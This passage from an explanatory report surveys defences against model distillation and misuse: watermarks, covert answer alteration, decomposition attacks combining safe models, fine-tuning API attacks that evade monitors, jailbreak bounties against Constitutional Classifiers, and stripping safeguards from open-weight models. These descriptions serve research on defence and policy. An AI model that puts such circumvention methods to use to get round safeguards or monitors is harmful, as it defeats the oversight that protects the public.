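The student models gained between 56 and 81 per cent of what they would have gained without the defence. The defence slowed them noticeably without making any individual answer worse.

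This avoids the trade-off for a customer with a single account, but not for customers who compare answers across accounts. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who run large evaluations from many accounts would get less varied answers, and propose giving them a separate, unlinked service. Ordinary users could also be misled. If two colleagues ask the model the same question to check its consistency, they may get the same mistake twice and take it for confirmation.

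The protection also depends on the distiller asking similar questions from different accounts. Using ten wordings of each problem therefore favours the defence. In Libon and colleagues' terms, the defence counters a large query budget Q but does little about a large data budget D. A distiller with ten times as many different problems would lose much less, and so would one that relays real customers' questions, as Anthropic says Moonshot did. Diao and colleagues say a distiller might work out the groups and send similar questions through one account, though that would at least make the account busier and easier to spot. They didn't test such a distiller, or one that then used reinforcement learning.

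### Proving copying afterwards

A provider that can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the teacher model's text that a student model picks up during training. A fingerprint identifies a particular model. A developer can use one, for instance, to recognise its own open model after somebody has fine-tuned it. Some writers also use "fingerprint" for a mark in the text.

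Many watermarks are statistical. Suppose a provider secretly picks half the vocabulary and adjusts its model so that 52 per cent of tokens, instead of 50, come from that half. In 10,000 tokens, chance would give 5,000 from the secret half, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,200 is four standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tries. A student trained partly on this text might show a weaker trace, say 50.5 per cent, and the provider would then need about 160,000 tokens to be equally sure. Diao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sander and colleagues that detected such traces in students even when only a small part of their training text was watermarked.

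Ma and colleagues object that statistical tests of this kind produce enough false alarms for a copier to deny everything. Their own watermark is a secret pairing of a trigger with a target, which the rewriter works into the reasoning traces. The provider later gives a suspect model the trigger and sees whether it responds with the target. They set four conditions for a good watermark:

- A student that trained on the marked text almost always passes the test.
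- A student that trained on unmarked text almost never does.
- The mark doesn't make the student less accurate.
- The mark doesn't make the teacher less accurate.

The third condition matters because a student that performed badly would give its developer a reason to look for the cause. Ma and colleagues report that they could detect their mark with a few questions and essentially no false alarms.

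Even a perfect test would show only that the student's training data contained marked text, not who collected the text or whether they broke any terms. People post chatbots' answers online, which is where Gudibande and colleagues found many of the answers they used, so a developer that trained on a public web page could fail the test without having done anything wrong.

A provider would need more than the test result to make a convincing case. It could deposit the secret trigger with a third party before the suspect model appeared, to show that it didn't choose the trigger afterwards to fit the result. It could run the same test on models that nobody suspects. It could also use different marks for different groups of accounts, so that a match would point to the group that supplied the text. The provider would still need other evidence, such as payments or request metadata, to tie those accounts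 to the company.

A careful copier can also try to remove the watermark. Javaheri and colleagues point out that rephrasing text often removes subtle patterns, and distillers have other reasons to rephrase what they collect. A watermark that survives would be useful in a lawsuit or a trade dispute, but only after the student model has been trained.

### Altering answers in secret

If an alteration's drawbacks are too serious to impose on all customers, a provider could apply it only to those it suspects of copying. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise this. Their summary refers to "suspected" attempts, but according to Hsiao (2026), the agencies advise providers to do it secretly and only for requests judged malicious with high confidence. Acting on suspicion alone would give altered answers to more honest customers.

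Anthropic may already use a similar defence. Libon and colleagues cite a blogger's analysis of leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to the blogger, Anthropic's API silently added fake software tools to the model's hidden instructions in some sessions to hinder distillation.

Altering answers secretly has an advantage for the provider over closing accounts. A distiller knows to open another account when one is closed, but if it doesn't notice that its answers are slightly degraded, it may keep paying for them and train a worse model. Even a rumour of altered answers could deter distillers, since they would have to check everything they bought. But the agencies report that Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so the distillers running large campaigns are the least likely to be fooled.

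A distiller can also use a program to check mathematics and code, but not legal advice or occupational writing, both of which the agencies say DeepSeek copied. Jiang's wrong answers likewise did most of their damage to general conversation. Covert alteration therefore probably works best in subjects where answers are hard to verify, but honest customers are also least likely to notice a problem in those subjects.

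In Allouah and colleagues' test, antidistillation sampling produced about five extra wrong answers per hundred. If it were applied to the 9,995 honest customers wrongly flagged by the hypothetical detector described earlier, and each asked a hundred such questions, they would receive roughly 50,000 extra wrong answers in total. A distiller who reweighted the responses would end up with a student model about five points less accurate, and might make up the difference with reinforcement learning.

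An honest customer who is blocked loses time but can complain or go elsewhere. If the model instead gives that customer a subtly wrong dosage or load calculation, the customer may act on it, and the harm can reach patients or tenants who never used the model. The provider would have caused that harm deliberately, based on a guess about who the customer was. On present evidence, the deterrent is too weak to justify this. A provider that wants to act on suspicion could link the seeds of suspected accounts, which doesn't make any single answer less accurate, or withhold the reasoning and tell the customer it has done so.

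## Misuse through permitted queries and fine-tuning services

Misusing a model, unlike copying it, may take only a few answers. Even if refusal training and filters prevented every answer that was dangerous by itself, people could still combine harmless answers into something harmful.

### Answers that add up

Suppose a firm with 200 employees runs an anonymous survey, and a manager wants to know who wrote a certain complaint. The personnel office won't name the author but will answer general questions. The manager learns from it that the author works in finance, cycles to work and joined the firm last year. Finance has 20 people, four of them cycle to work, and only one of those four joined last year. The manager now knows who wrote the complaint, although no single answer identified the author.

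Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, call someone who works like this an inferential adversary. A security adversary, by contrast, tries to force a forbidden answer out of the model, for instance with a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting that gets round the safeguards. Glukhov and colleagues measure what an inferential adversary gains as impermissible information leakage:

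IIL = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

where the two probabilities are the adversary's confidence in the correct answer before and after questioning the model. The manager starts at 1 in 200. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.12 after the first answer, 0.98 after the second and 5.3 after the third. The third answer seems to do most of the damage, but this depends on the other two. If 40 of the 200 employees joined last year, the same answer given first would have leaked only 0.04. A filter that looks at one answer at a time can't see the difference.

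Multiplying by p_after keeps the measure from exaggerating small gains. A rise from 10 to 90 per cent and a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent are both ninefold, but only after the first does the adversary more or less know the answer. The formula gives 1.98 for the first rise and 0.02 for the second.

Glukhov and colleagues had small models question a larger one that had filters on its inputs and outputs. The test used multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. Asking harmless sub-questions leaked more information than an established automated jailbreak in all four comparisons, although the difference in one of them could easily be due to chance. In the biology test with the more successful small model, leakage was 0.95 for the sub-questions and 0.43 for the jailbreak. The sub-questions also triggered fewer flags from the filters, about one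 for every three attacks, while the jailbreak triggered more than one per attack. Picking the right option out of four requires much less than using the knowledge, so the experiment is stronger evidence of a weakness in filters than of a danger to the public.

A provider could in principle guarantee a limit on leakage, but customers would be unlikely to accept the result. If each answer leaks at most ε and the answers are independent, k answers leak at most kε. To keep the total within 0.1 over 100 answers, the provider must limit each answer to 0.001. Glukhov and colleagues propose doing this by randomly withholding answers. If the most revealing answer could leak 0.1, the model can give its real answer only 1 per cent of the time. They also prove that any method with such a guarantee limits what honest users can learn where their interests overlap with the adversary's. The guarantee would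 also fail if the adversary opened a second account.

### A strong model and a weak one

An adversary can also divide the work between models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) points out that many harmful tasks consist of a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. A well-guarded leading model will do the difficult part and a weaker model that lacks effective safeguards will do the rest, so the adversary doesn't have to trick either model.

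In one test, the task was to write programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, never succeeded alone because it refused. Meta's open Llama 2 70B succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time because it wasn't capable enough. Together they succeeded 43 per cent of the time. Splitting the task and giving both parts to the same model helped little or not at all, so the gain came from combining the two models.

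The weak model still has to be fairly capable. With the smaller Llama 2 13B, the combination reached only 4 per cent. GPT-4 judged all the results and no security professionals checked them, but a few wrong verdicts could not explain a jump from 3 to 43 per cent.

These models and percentages are now long out of date, but a developer that finds its model safe in isolation has still tested only part of the risk. Even a test of the model in combination with others becomes outdated when somebody releases a better open model. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing for as long as they offer a model.

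### Training on permitted answers

An adversary who combines models in this way has to go back to the strong one for every new task, and the provider can close the account. Fine-tuning the weak model on the strong one's answers removes that dependence. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, used ordinary distillation, with only harmless chemistry in the training data, and then tested the student on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. They measured how much of the gap to an unrestricted leading model the student had closed:

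gap closed = (student − original open model) / (leading model − original open model)

If the original scored 2, the leading model 4 and the student 2.8, for example, the student would have closed 40 per cent of the gap. In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B closed 39 per cent of the gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its teacher. With the stronger Claude 4 Opus as teacher, it closed 71 per cent. Both figures measure the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is less than a year older than Claude 4 Opus. The second student may have been much further behind Claude 4 Opus itself.

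The open model's improvement depended on the stronger model's answers. Training it on its own answers, or on chemistry textbooks, helped little or made it worse. But the textbooks were at school and undergraduate level, so this comparison does not show how useful more specialised public material would have been.

Safeguards reduced the gain by about a third. A student trained on harmful answers closed 51 per cent of the gap, and one trained on harmless answers from the same teacher closed 34 per cent. The teacher's strength mattered more, since harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus helped the student more than harmful ones from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

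Kaunismaa and colleagues also tested a demonstration version of Claude behind Anthropic's special filters for chemical weapons. It refused 99.92 per cent of their original harmless questions. They then trained the student on a different set of harmless answers from it, which closed 49 per cent of the gap, compared with 47 per cent with an unfiltered teacher. The filters would have made the system nearly useless to an honest chemist, yet they gave essentially no protection against this kind of training.

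The scores warrant some caution. An AI judge compared the answers and agreed with human experts about which of two was better in 88 per cent of cases. But it caught only about half of the mistakes that the researchers had planted, and in this field one wrong detail can ruin a whole procedure. Closing 39 per cent of the gap in scores doesn't mean that a student model has a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at a task.

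Even so, the result limits what a provider can claim. It may truthfully say that its model refuses dangerous requests even though access to the model makes other people's models more dangerous. To support the broader claim that its API is safe, a provider would have to fine-tune the best open models on its own model's permitted answers and test what they could then do. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that training on answers about less closely related sciences closed only 7 to 17 per cent of the gap, so it might be enough to restrict a narrow field to customers whose identity and purpose the provider has checked.

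A provider can also hold back its strongest models. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay explaining the decision, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards, how the developer tests them, and which other models those people can get.

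### Fine-tuning services

A customer who uses a fine-tuning service changes how the model behaves, but the provider still runs the model. *Surgery* (2026) points out that the provider is also responsible for what the model does. The provider sees only the customer's data and has to guess the customer's intent from it.

Honest customers can gain a good deal from fine-tuning services. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), fine-tuning on expert demonstrations once gave GPT-4o the best score at the time on a software repair test. Companies also use fine-tuning to fix the format of answers or to teach a cheap model to do one job well.

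Providers usually run a classifier over the uploaded examples and reject the dataset if it flags too many. This works against openly harmful material, but much less well against data that weakens refusals without containing anything harmful. *DataShield* (2026) reports that even ordinary instruction datasets can have this effect, and that standard toxicity filters miss the examples responsible. It proposes scoring each example by how far that example pushes the model towards complying with requests in general. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the damage from ordinary data as sometimes comparable to that of a deliberate attack. A bank that trains a customer-service model on thousands of polite, obliging replies might weaken the model's safeguards without meaning to.

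An attacker can misuse a fine-tuning service without submitting any harmful examples. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's models on examples that were all harmless and typical of what the models already wrote. The resulting models answered multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's rules forbid. OpenAI's screening didn't stop this, and neither did a stricter monitor that the researchers built, which had caught earlier attacks. Because the harm lay in a pattern across the examples, classifying each example more accurately wouldn't help.

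The attack is of limited use because it extracts information very slowly, with each choice among four options conveying at most two bits. But it shows that a provider can't rely on checking examples one by one, however good the checks are. The provider can also test the finished model with dangerous requests before letting the customer use it. This should reveal a general loss of refusals, as in the bank's case, but could miss a model that misbehaves only in a form known to the person who trained it. A natural next step is to look for patterns across the whole dataset, though Davies and colleagues expect this to be difficult because datasets can be very large.

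OpenAI is ending its self-serve fine-tuning service. It closed the service to organisations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 to those that hadn't recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Their fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models, which it will do on January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI gives no reason, so the decision may have more to do with cost or demand than with misuse. Either way, a small company that depends on a fine-tuned model now has to rebuild its product around prompts, or move to another provider or an open model.

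### Classifiers and the requests they refuse

The best-documented filters for a commercial model are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called the "constitution". They had a model generate examples of both and used these to train two classifiers. One checks requests, and the other checks answers as the model writes them and can stop an answer partway through.

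Anthropic's main concern in testing a prototype defence was the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly all questions in a dangerous field. It offered up to $15,000 for one, and about 183 people spent an estimated 4,700 hours attacking the prototype. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of Claude's ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

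Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to guard against misuse for chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations and added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. These are good results, but people hadn't spent thousands of hours attacking this version, as they had with the prototype, so neither system was shown to combine the prototype's robustness with the newer version's low refusal rate. Anthropic later said that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak.

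Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, improved the design in three steps. First, an exchange classifier reads each answer together with the request, which makes coded language easier to recognise. Second, the two-stage screening described earlier reduces the computation needed. Third, the final system uses a probe as the first stage. The probe is a simple calculation on numbers that the model has already produced while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. A serious failure in the table is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

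| System | Serious failures found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing (original design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is the saving in computing. The final system adds roughly 1 per cent to the computing needed to run a model, which removes one of the main excuses for not using it.

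The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts of serious failures are so small. At the failure rate of the two-stage system without the probe, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious failures on average, so finding one is hardly evidence of improvement. At the original design's rate, they would produce 3.7, and testers would still find one or none about 12 per cent of the time by luck. Paid testers may also miss failures. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

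Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent fall from the first system's 0.38 per cent. But Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of only 0.073 per cent for the original design with its thresholds set for their comparison, so much of that fall seems to come from something other than the new design. One refusal in 2,000 requests is a small burden for most people, but it falls mainly on those who work near the forbidden subjects. Sharma and colleagues found false alarms more noticeable in chemistry, and the guarded demonstration system refused 26 per cent of the questions in a standard test of advanced chemistry.

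The classifiers also make successful jailbreaks less useful, because an attacker has to disguise both the question and the answer, which makes the model less accurate. One such disguise cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74 per cent to 49 per cent, and another cut it to 32 per cent. Someone who asks only permitted questions needs no disguise and so avoids this loss of accuracy.

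### Watching accounts instead of requests

As with distillation, a provider can notice harm that builds up across requests only by looking at them together, which is easier when there are more of them. Kaunismaa and colleagues used about 5,000 questions on closely related subjects for most of their experiments, which would stand out in an ordinary customer's history. The attacks by Glukhov and colleagues typically took six exchanges, and six reasonable questions look like a student's normal use. The adversary can also split those questions among different providers.

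The provider also needs to know who is sending requests. Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has required services to get its approval before giving other people direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). An app that only uses a model for its own features doesn't need this approval. The rule could help OpenAI link related requests that would otherwise arrive mixed with others under a reseller's name.

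Monitoring that links a customer's queries is necessary because queries can reveal more together than separately, but for the same reason it reduces honest customers' privacy. Somebody might ask a chatbot about the side effects of an epilepsy drug, the rules for giving up a driving licence, and jobs within walking distance. Each question reveals little, but a provider that stores and links them can infer a diagnosis that the customer never mentioned. So could a thief who stole the records or a court that demanded them.

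A provider could limit the loss of privacy by deleting requests after a short time unless they involve one of a few dangerous fields. Most customers would lose very little, but chemists and biologists would face nearly all of the surveillance in addition to most of the mistaken refusals.

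## Releasing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the power to monitor or withdraw the model, as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out. If the model later proves dangerous, the developer can't undo the release. Keeping a model closed preserves the option to release it later if it proves harmless.

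### What the developer can no longer do

Removing a model's safeguards takes some skill, but only one person has to do it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the people who might misuse an open model into four groups, from ordinary users to teams with resources like a developer's own. A provider can refuse access to some of these groups, but a published model is available to all of them. A professional team can remove the refusals and upload the result, and ordinary users can then run it without changing anything. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models and so has a commercial interest in open release.

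Fixes to an open model spread less easily than copies with the safeguards removed. The provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once, but each company that has built on an open model must choose to install the new version, and some never will. Tse and colleagues point out that a flaw in a popular base model can therefore cause many products to fail at the same time. The developer also loses any means of labelling what the model writes, because anyone who runs the weights can switch a watermark off or train it away.

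Some leading open models hardly need their safeguards removed. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cybersecurity tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the test tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed. They blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did, but the model seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese ones.

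GLM-5.3 followed in August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attacks, and never worked on Claude when its safeguards were on. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI and SaferAI, which do not, found similar results with GLM-5.2.

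### What users gain

A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient details to anyone. It also gets a model that no provider can change or discontinue, a protection that companies building products on OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not have. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples from markets too small to interest a large provider. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone.

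Open models are often cheaper too, for attackers as well as legitimate users. AISI's simulated network attacks used up to 100 million tokens per run, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro got less far in the attacks, so a fairer comparison uses only tasks that both it and Opus 4.5 always solved. Those cost $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro.

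Some research is possible only with the weights. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, the American developer of the open Inkling models, notes that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is by studying open models directly. They found, for example, that changing a single direction in a model's internal activity could remove refusals. Closed providers can use that knowledge too. Repeating a developer's training from scratch would also require its data and code, which developers rarely publish. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the standard definition of open source.

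The weak safeguards that worry SaferAI can also help defenders, who sometimes need a model that won't refuse. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's models, leading American models declined to help because of their guardrails, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2.

### Risk compared with what

Nearly everything harmful that people might do with an open model, they could also attempt without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed to judge a release by its marginal risk:

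marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises Kapoor and colleagues' six-step method for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists. The assessor specifies the threat, estimates the existing risk and examines the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence of marginal risk, asks how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research of the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Studies had disagreed partly because they covered different steps and made different assumptions.

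The answer depends heavily on what "without it" means. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that is good at finding software flaws, and analysts can estimate how many small firms will suffer a break-in each year. These numbers are invented.

| What attackers can use | Break-ins a year | Marginal risk of the new model against this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hacking tools | 1,000 | 450 |
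| Those tools and closed models | 1,100 | 350 |
| All of these and existing open models | 1,400 | 50 |
| All of these and the new model | 1,450 | – |

The right figure for deciding on this release is the 50 extra break-ins a year that it adds, because attackers will have everything else whatever the developer decides. A critic could truthfully say that the technology as a whole causes 450 a year, but that figure is more useful to a government deciding how much to spend on protecting small firms.

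The marginal risk also depends on how soon another company would publish an equally good model. If that would happen three months later, the release only brings the harm forward, adding 50 × 3/12, or about 12 break-ins in total. Defenders can also use the model. If it helped them prevent 80 break-ins a year, there would be 1,370 instead of 1,450, and the marginal risk would be −30.

#### When small steps add up

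A rule based only on marginal risk can permit a series of releases that nobody would have approved together. If it permits any release that adds fewer than 60 break-ins a year, ten releases that add 50 each all pass, and firms suffer 500 more break-ins a year. The rule doesn't limit the total because each release raises the baseline against which the next is measured.

Developers can reply that withholding the weights would achieve little, since a competitor would soon release a similar model. This may be correct for each developer individually, but if five developers all reason this way, each counts only the risk it adds in the few months before the next release, while together they cause the whole increase. Developers also benefit under this argument from following a careless competitor, because after one reckless release every later one looks harmless.

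A better reply is that defences improve between releases. If firms prevent 40 more break-ins a year by the time of each new release, the ten releases add 100 instead of 500, and if they prevent 60 more, the total falls. Tse and colleagues build this into their framework by asking how much harm a society can absorb at the time of release. On this view, small steps are safer than one large step, as long as defenders have time to respond to each one.

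A developer could also apply a second test against a fixed baseline, for instance by refusing any release that would bring the total above 1,600. In the example, four releases would bring the total to exactly 1,600, and the fifth would fail the test. This limits the accumulated harm, but it seems unfair to the fifth developer, whose model is no worse than the other four. It works only if all the developers accept the limit or somebody can impose it.

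### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

Most developers had assessed open models by checking how often the published version refused dangerous requests. That is a poor measure of the risk from someone who will retrain the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker and tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before OpenAI published it in August 2025.

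They assumed an adversary who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had skilled staff, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, while general ability stayed about the same. They then trained the model further in biology, using specialist questions and teaching it to make better use of a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text.

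The comparison models were three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. In the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by tricking it or splitting a task into harmless parts.

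The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It roughly matched the open models on two tests, was slightly ahead on a third and clearly ahead on the fourth. On external tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. Extra training in cybersecurity had little effect, and gpt-oss stayed behind o3. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

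Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological risk but would not substantially increase attackers' capabilities, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. Some of the study's limitations support that conclusion and others weaken it. The researchers did not retrain the rival open models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. However, using o3 without refusals as a baseline assumes that an attacker could get past all of its safeguards, so the true baseline was lower to the extent that those safeguards work. The training sets were also small and the software tools simple, so a real attacker might have got more out of the model. OpenAI also had a conflict of interest because it was evaluating its own model.

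Thinking Machines did a similar study of Inkling in 2026. The company trained versions that complied with harmful requests and had four outside organisations test the model. It found no material risk beyond that of existing open models. Thinking Machines calls such a finding "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling would make dangerous abilities easier to use.

By then the baseline was much higher. One of AISI's simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 before it stalled. In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could attack six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.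 A new model as capable as gpt-oss would now add practically nothing to the risk, and the same is true of one as capable as GLM-5.3. The second model would be far more dangerous, yet its developer could publish it after the same kind of comparison that cleared gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues foresaw this problem and warned that developers should consider absolute risk as well.

### Making safeguards survive retraining

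A safeguard for an open model has to withstand whatever its new owners do to the weights. Let θ be the published weights, A an attack that turns them into new weights A(θ), and H a measure of harmful capability. The developer looks for weights that keep

max H(A(θ)), over every attack A in a set S

as low as possible without making the model less useful. Some methods do this by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the weights until the attacks achieve little. The aim, as Tse and colleagues describe it, is to make removing the safeguard almost as much work as training the model again.

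The difficulty is the set S, since the developer can test only the attacks it thinks of. Qi, Wei and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that claims of durability depend on which attacks the testers try. Suppose that ten attacks are possible, and that a defended model scores 25 per cent on a test of dangerous knowledge under nine of them but 70 per cent under the tenth. The average is 29.5 per cent, but an attacker who tries all ten gets 70, and a developer who tested only the first nine would have reported 25.

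Unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge, has mostly hidden the knowledge without removing it. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have reversed the effects of leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the forgotten subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls tamper-resistant training promising but hard to make robust.

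#### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the pre-training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) does this by filtering out whole documents about dangerous subjects. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist harmful fine-tuning far better than models given safeguards after training, with no loss of unrelated abilities. They consider filtering one of the most durable defences available.

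It makes sense that this would work best for biology. Thinking Machines argues that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of experimental findings that a model learns from specific documents and couldn't easily work out without them. An attacker would have to collect those documents and train the model on them, which takes more effort and expertise than recovering knowledge the model already has.

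Tse and colleagues note that a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information from its prompt or a search tool, so an attacker may not need to train it further. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look for. It is also unclear which documents produce which abilities, so a developer may remove a lot of ordinary chemistry and still miss something important.

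OpenAI took a milder approach with gpt-oss, filtering out some hazardous material and roughly halving several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, for which OpenAI hadn't halved these datasets, and found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. This suggests that thinning out the data is not enough. It doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model may learn a fact just as well from half as many documents, even if it can't learn the fact when all of them are removed.

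Filtering is less promising for cybersecurity, where dangerous skill overlaps with ordinary programming. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and owes all its improvements to post-training. Its scores on tests of exploiting software flaws more than doubled, so choosing different pre-training text would probably not have prevented the gain. The card calls these abilities emergent and says they developed faster than Z.ai expected, while Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. Both accounts could be true if practice at finding flaws also made the model better at exploiting them, but the gain would still have come at least partly from Z.ai's choice of training.

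Newer ideas remain far from practical use. Researchers have tried to confine selected abilities to modules that a developer could leave out of the published version, but they have done this only in small models. Others propose encrypting the weights so that people can run or modify a model only with authorisation, but nobody has demonstrated this at the scale of leading models. Many developers publish a separate filter with the weights, which helps honest companies, but an attacker can leave it out. For now, a developer deciding whether to publish should assume that attackers can remove the model's safeguards.

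### From a closed model to an open one

A closed model's capabilities can become openly available if a company distils the model, with or without permission, and publishes the student model's weights. Anyone the licence allows can then train on the student's answers without dealing with the original provider. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can "freely distill" them from that developer's open model.

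American companies can do this too, as Thinking Machines did when it trained Inkling partly on data from Moonshot's Kimi. Anthropic says Moonshot distilled Claude, so Inkling may have learned something from Claude indirectly, though how much, if anything, is unknown.

Distillation is only one way open models catch up. The overall time they take is easier to measure, and it roughly indicates how long keeping a model closed delays public access to its abilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on an index of general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on December 3, 2026, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

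The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until somebody publishes a better open model. A figure measured on the day of a release therefore makes open models look closer than they usually are.

| Measurement | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
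| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The last figure comes from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests and different models, so the figure doesn't show that open models have fallen further behind since July. AISI found that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had measured in its own earlier tests, which covered models released between January and September 2025. It also cautioned that closed models had made an unusually large jump in April 2026, and that its results couldn't be used to predict how soon open models would match it.

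Overall lags may also be longer than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Some developers may be preparing their models for the public tests. Raschka points out that closed developers also have unreleased models, so an ability may exist inside a company well before the measured lag begins.

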